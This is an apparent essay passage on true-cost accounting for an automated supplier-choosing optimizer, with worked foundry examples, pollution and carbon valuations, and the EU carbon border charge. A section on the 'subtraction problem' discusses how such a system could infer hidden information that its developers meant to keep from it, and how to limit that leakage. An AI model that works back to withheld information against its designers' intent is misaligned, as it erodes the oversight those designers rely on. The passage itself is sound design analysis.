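A buyer that charges for a harm instead of forbidding it needs a figure for that harm at each supplier. True-cost accounting provides one by estimating a product's hidden costs in money and adding them to its market price. When it is used as a filter, this calculation is done before the optimizer runs, and the optimizer receives only the total.

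For foundry C, the buyer's staff trace the casting to the furnace, list the harms (here, fumes and unpaid overtime), and measure them. Suppose each casting releases 0.1 kilograms of fine particles, and C underpays the night shift by 5 per casting. If a kilogram of particles does 100 worth of damage, the hidden costs per casting are 10 for the fumes and 5 for the overtime. The staff do the same for A and B, find nothing to add, and pass only the last column of the table to the optimizer.

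| Supplier | Quote | Fumes | Unpaid overtime | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 0 | 0 | 112 |
| B | 104 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| C | 104 | 10 | 5 | 119 |

C's price rises from 104 to 119, so B wins the order. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to produce this result, because any correction above zero puts B ahead of C. A correction above 8 puts A ahead of C as well.

### Valuing wages, fumes and carbon

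The best-known method for products comes from True Price, a foundation that identifies the most harmful stages of production, collects data on them and multiplies each harm by a standard value. The method is based on people's rights. True Price's *Remediation guidelines for true pricing* (2025) defines a hidden cost as what it would cost to remedy a breach of social or environmental rights and prevent another, of which the damage to the victim is only part.

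Underpayment is the simplest case, because the hidden cost is the money the worker should have received. True Price's assessments count workers paid less than a living wage, so they don't need to distinguish lawfully low wages from withheld ones, which can't be done from prices alone. If a worker gets 6 an hour and a living wage is 9, the correction is 3 whether the legal minimum is 6 or 8. But someone has to find out what the worker was paid, and a buyer who objects only to illegal pay will think the correction is too large.

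Putting a price on forced labour requires a judgement about how bad it is. *Data Sources for True Cost Accounting*, an online guide, lists True Price's values in 2024 euros as up to €139,000 for a full-time year of forced labour and €42 for an hour of hazardous child labour. At 1,800 hours a year, the first figure is about €77 an hour. If a casting took an hour of forced labour, adding that amount to its price would outweigh almost any price advantage and usually have the same effect as a ban. True Price's *Child Labour* acknowledges that no monetary value can truly capture the harm.

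For pollution, many analysts use tables from CE Delft, a Dutch research firm. Its *Environmental Prices Handbook EU version 2024* (2024) gives lower, central and upper values for more than 500 substances, and the ranges are wide. Within months, CE Delft's *Erratum Environmental Prices Handbook* (2025) replaced several of the values, including those for fine particles, which had run from €61.7 to €138.1 per kilogram. If the quotes are in euros, the old range would put C's corrected price between about 115 and 123. C loses to A and B across that range, but it might beat a lawful foundry that quoted 118.

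These values also assume an average source at an average place in the EU, so they could be badly wrong for C's fumes. Location matters little for CFC-11, the banned foam gas, because it damages the ozone layer wherever it escapes. The earlier 2021 edition of CE Delft's *Environmental Prices Handbook* valued CFC-11 emissions at €306 per kilogram, or €306,000 per tonne. Chinese foam makers saved about $150 per tonne by using it. Even if only a tenth of the gas escaped, the harm would be about 200 times the saving.

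Estimates of the cost of carbon dioxide emissions differ enough to change decisions. The same edition put a tonne at €57, in 2015 euros. *Methodological Convention 3.2 for the Assessment of Environmental Costs*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), used €300, and True Price uses €312. Suppose one steel costs €600 per tonne and its production emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne made, while a cleaner one costs €750 and emits half a tonne. The cleaner steel has the lower total only if the carbon price is above €100 per tonne. An optimizer that receives only the totals can't tell that the result depended on the carbon price chosen, and neither can anyone who reviews only its inputs.

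The largest totals come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Its 2023 report put the hidden costs of the world's food systems at more than $10 trillion a year and possibly $12 trillion, nearly 10% of world output, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). The 2024 edition covered 156 countries and gave a total of about $12 trillion. Unhealthy diets accounted for $8.1 trillion of that, according to TABLE, a food-research platform.

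The FAO's totals are of limited use to an optimizer choosing suppliers. The diet costs depend on what people eat, so two sugar mills would get the same correction for those costs even if one poisoned a river. The remaining $3.9 trillion or so includes the kind of environmental and social harm that weak regulation allows, but a national total doesn't show which mill caused it. The figures are better suited to arguing that food prices omit a lot than to correcting any particular price.

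### The EU's charge on carbon at the border

EU law makes this kind of correction for one harm, greenhouse gas emissions. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Charges have applied to imports since January 2026, but nobody has paid yet because the certificates importers must buy, one per tonne of emissions, go on sale in February 2027. Importers of at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must hand over their first certificates by 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, a network of governments that use carbon markets.

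The certificate price follows the EU's own carbon market. It was €75.28 in the second quarter of 2026 and €82.32 in the third, as SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* reports. EU steelmakers still get most of their permits free, so importers get a similar deduction, which will shrink to nothing by 2034.

An importer can have a mill's emissions verified or use a default value. For defaults in 2026, the charge per tonne of steel is

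$$p\,(1.10\,E - 0.975\,b),$$

where $p$ is the certificate price, $E$ is the default emissions for that product and country, and $b$ is the benchmark for the deduction. SMM, a Shanghai firm that reports metal prices, works this out for a common cold-rolled stainless steel. Indonesia's default is 8.69 tonnes and the benchmark is 1.27, so at €75.28 the charge comes to about €626.

The factor of 1.10 is a 10% mark-up. The recitals in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025) explain that a default starts from the country's average, and some mills are dirtier than average. The Commission can't easily check how much foreign mills vary, so it based the mark-up on the variation among European ones. For steel, the mark-up rises to 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

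If the Commission lacks reliable data for a product, it can use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions. If a manufacturer can't say which country an ingredient came from, that ingredient gets the value of the country with the highest emissions. Otherwise, a firm using very dirty steel could save money by claiming not to know the steel's origin.

The table gives some of SMM's results in euros per tonne. The figures for hot-rolled coil, an ordinary steel sheet, come from SMM's *What does CBAM add to a tonne of steel?* and use the higher third-quarter price.

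| Origin | Cold-rolled stainless steel | Hot-rolled coil |
|---|---|---|
| India | 445 | 278 |
| China | 370 | 179 |
| Countries without their own value | 322 | 257 |
| Japan | 185 | 80 |

The Commission made mistakes in these tables. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) reproduces a regulation from July 2026 that corrects them retroactively. Officials had assembled the tables in a hurry, copied some values wrongly, and left out values for products from seven countries, including Zambia and Albania. Exporters in those countries therefore faced default values at least as high as the correct ones.

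There is some early evidence that the charge affects trade as intended. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026) matched Indian steel firms' exports to independent estimates of their emissions. While importers only had to report emissions, high-emission firms significantly reduced the quantity they sold to the EU, and low-emission firms maintained theirs.

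In the first half of 2026, the EU's finished steel imports rose 70% from Indonesia and 40% from China but fell 25% from Vietnam, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER*. The drop came even though Vietnam's charge on hot-rolled coil, at €103, is well below China's. This doesn't show that the charge has failed, since total imports had surged just before it began, countries sell different mixes of steel, and nobody has had to pay yet.

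A more basic problem is that exporters can send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026) estimates in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the charge on Chinese exports would be €1,385 million in 2034 if the goods had average Chinese emissions. If China sent its lowest-carbon products instead, the charge would fall to €303 million, even if China's total emissions didn't fall. China could do this easily, because the steel it sells to Europe under the scheme is only 0.8% of its flat steel output. A single firm that corrects its input prices has the same problem, since C can sell its castings to a buyer that doesn't.

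On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on measures against this "resource shuffling". They also agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products from 2028, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. An importing country that corrects another country's prices also decides how strict that country's rules should have been. The Indian and South African governments have objected to the whole scheme as unilateral, and Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) notes that many people see it as unfair to developing countries.

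### The subtraction problem

If the staff value every harm correctly, foundries no longer gain from operating where inspectors never come. The optimizer has no reason to move orders there, and B still benefits from its cheap hydropower.

But a system that sees both the market price and the corrected price can subtract one from the other and get 0 for A, 0 for B and 15 for C. This distinguishes B from C, which the market price alone could not do because both quoted 104. The bid-rigging programs and the probes for hidden conditions needed labels that investigators had produced, and the corrections provide such labels for every supplier, already in numbers. With corrections for several goods, the system might also separate lax labour rules from lax pollution rules, as the buyer did with gloves and leather.

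Keeping the two prices apart is hard. The system may have trained on market prices before anyone built the filter. It may also need invoices to stay within a budget, and C's invoice will show 104.

Anyone with the formula for the EU's carbon border charge can work back from €626 to Indonesia's 8.69 tonnes of emissions. That figure doesn't directly measure weak regulation, because emissions also depend on the ore and on whether the local power stations burn coal. The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad is a much better measure. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that importers can deduct only what the producer effectively paid, after free permits and refunds. Suppose two mills' steel would each owe 240, but one mill's charge is 180 because it paid 60 at home. A system that knows both mills' emissions can then learn how much each government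 collected, whatever its laws required.

The British version, which starts in January 2027, will reveal less at first. For steel, it will use one default per product in 2027 and 2028, whatever the country of origin, according to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026). Subtracting the default charge would therefore give the same number for every country. The drawback is that an importer relying on defaults gains nothing by buying from a cleaner country. Britain plans to introduce country-specific values in 2029.

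Even a system that sees only corrected prices can learn something about enforcement. Suppose inspectors start visiting C every month. C now spends 3 per casting on filters and 5 on overtime, so its quote rises to 112 and its hidden costs fall to zero. Its corrected price falls from 119 to 112. Inspections raise the market price but lower the corrected price, so a system trained on corrected prices would learn that castings get cheaper when recorded visits increase.

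To remove the signal, the staff would have to add only the 8 that C saves by breaking the rules. C's corrected price would then be 112 before and after the inspections. But that leaves out 7 of the damage from fumes, so C would beat a lawful foundry that quoted 115, although C's full cost is 119. For the overtime, the two corrections are equal, because C saves exactly what the workers lose. For pollution they usually differ, as the figures for CFC-11 show, and a developer then has to choose between a correction that hides enforcement from the system and one that leads it to the right supplier.

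The people who build the filter also need all the knowledge that the developers kept from the system. To find the 5 of unpaid overtime, somebody has to know the legal rate, the hours worked and the wages paid, and probably has to talk to the night-shift workers. If the developers use a language model for this, it would at least be separate from the system that places the orders, which has some value as long as the two exchange only totals.

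### Errors that rise to the top

No real set of corrections will be exact. If the staff overestimate a supplier's hidden costs, the supplier drops down the ranking and the error has no effect. If they underestimate those costs, the supplier moves up and may win. So the optimizer will tend to pick a supplier whose correction is too low, even if the corrections are right on average.

In the earlier example of 50 suppliers, suppose each of the five violators also has hidden costs of 15, and the 45 compliant suppliers have none.

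| Correction | Chance that the cheapest supplier is a violator |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Exact | 0.2% |
| Right on average, but typically off by 10 for each violator | 25% |
| Exact, except that each violator has a 30% chance of passing as compliant | 36% |

Exact corrections almost eliminate the problem. With errors of 10 in either direction, the cheapest supplier is still more likely to be a violator than one picked at random. In the last row, violators can use false papers to avoid the correction. On average only one or two of the 50 suppliers succeed, but they keep their cost advantage, so they win often.

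Suppliers can also choose which error applies to them. Under the EU scheme, a mill can submit verified emissions or let its customers use the default, and will prefer whichever is cheaper. SMM calculates that for the stainless steel in the example, an Indonesian mill will do better with the default in 2027 if it emits more than 9.33 tonnes per tonne of steel. A mill that emitted 12 tonnes would need about 11.9 certificates with verified data but only 9.2 with the default. At the latest certificate price, using the default would make its steel look roughly €220 per tonne cheaper than it should.

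Companies can also save money by falsifying the steel's origin. Malaysia has no default value of its own for this steel, so the general value applies, and importers pay about €304 per tonne less than they would for Indonesian steel. The general value is an average of ten high-emission countries, so it will always be lower than the value for the worst of them, and exporters there have a reason to pass their steel off as another country's. Since July 2026 the EU's steel quota rules have required importers to report where the steel was melted and poured, which should make this harder.

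### Defaults, lists and audits

One remedy is to assume the worst about a supplier until it proves otherwise. This removes the reward for having no records, and it can cost the buyer little. Suppose 15 of the 45 compliant suppliers can't document their conditions, and the buyer adds such a large correction to their prices that they never win. The cheapest of the other 30 costs 89.8 on average, compared with 89.0 for the cheapest of all 45.

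The 15 honest suppliers are harmed most, since they lose every order. Small firms are most likely to be among them, because checking a plant costs about the same however little it sells. Neder estimates that for Chinese flat steel in 2026, an exporter selling less than 550 tonnes a year to the EU may be better off accepting the default than paying to collect its own data. Wu (2026) similarly reported in *‘It’s absurd’* that smaller Chinese steel producers with greener technology are often hit hardest. A pessimistic default also has no effect on a violator with convincing false papers.

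An exclusion list, the natural choice for forced labour, also limits the subtraction problem, because the system can't subtract a correction for a supplier it is never shown. But it is hard to decide whom to list. In a regulation on organic food published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Commission says that investigators abroad often can't establish suspected breaches because they lack information about the source of contamination. It therefore decided to consider suspected as well as established cases when listing high-risk products and countries. Requiring proof will miss many violators where enforcement is weak, but listing suppliers on suspicion will exclude some honest ones.

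The buyer can also audit the winning supplier before placing the order. The search tends to bring the suppliers with the most doubtful corrections to the top, so the audit goes where it is most useful. In the case with false papers, the cheapest supplier has a 36% chance of being a violator. An audit that catches four in five violators would reduce the chance of buying from one to about 7%, plus a little more for the risk that a replacement supplier is also a violator. This takes one or two visits instead of 50.

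I think the audit is the most useful of the three for a buyer with a limited budget, though it works best after a reasonable correction. Without one, the auditors would spend much of their time rejecting one winner after another. Their visits also show how far off the corrections were. If the auditors use that only to fix the winners' figures, the next search will pick another supplier whose costs are underestimated, so they also need to visit some losing suppliers at random.
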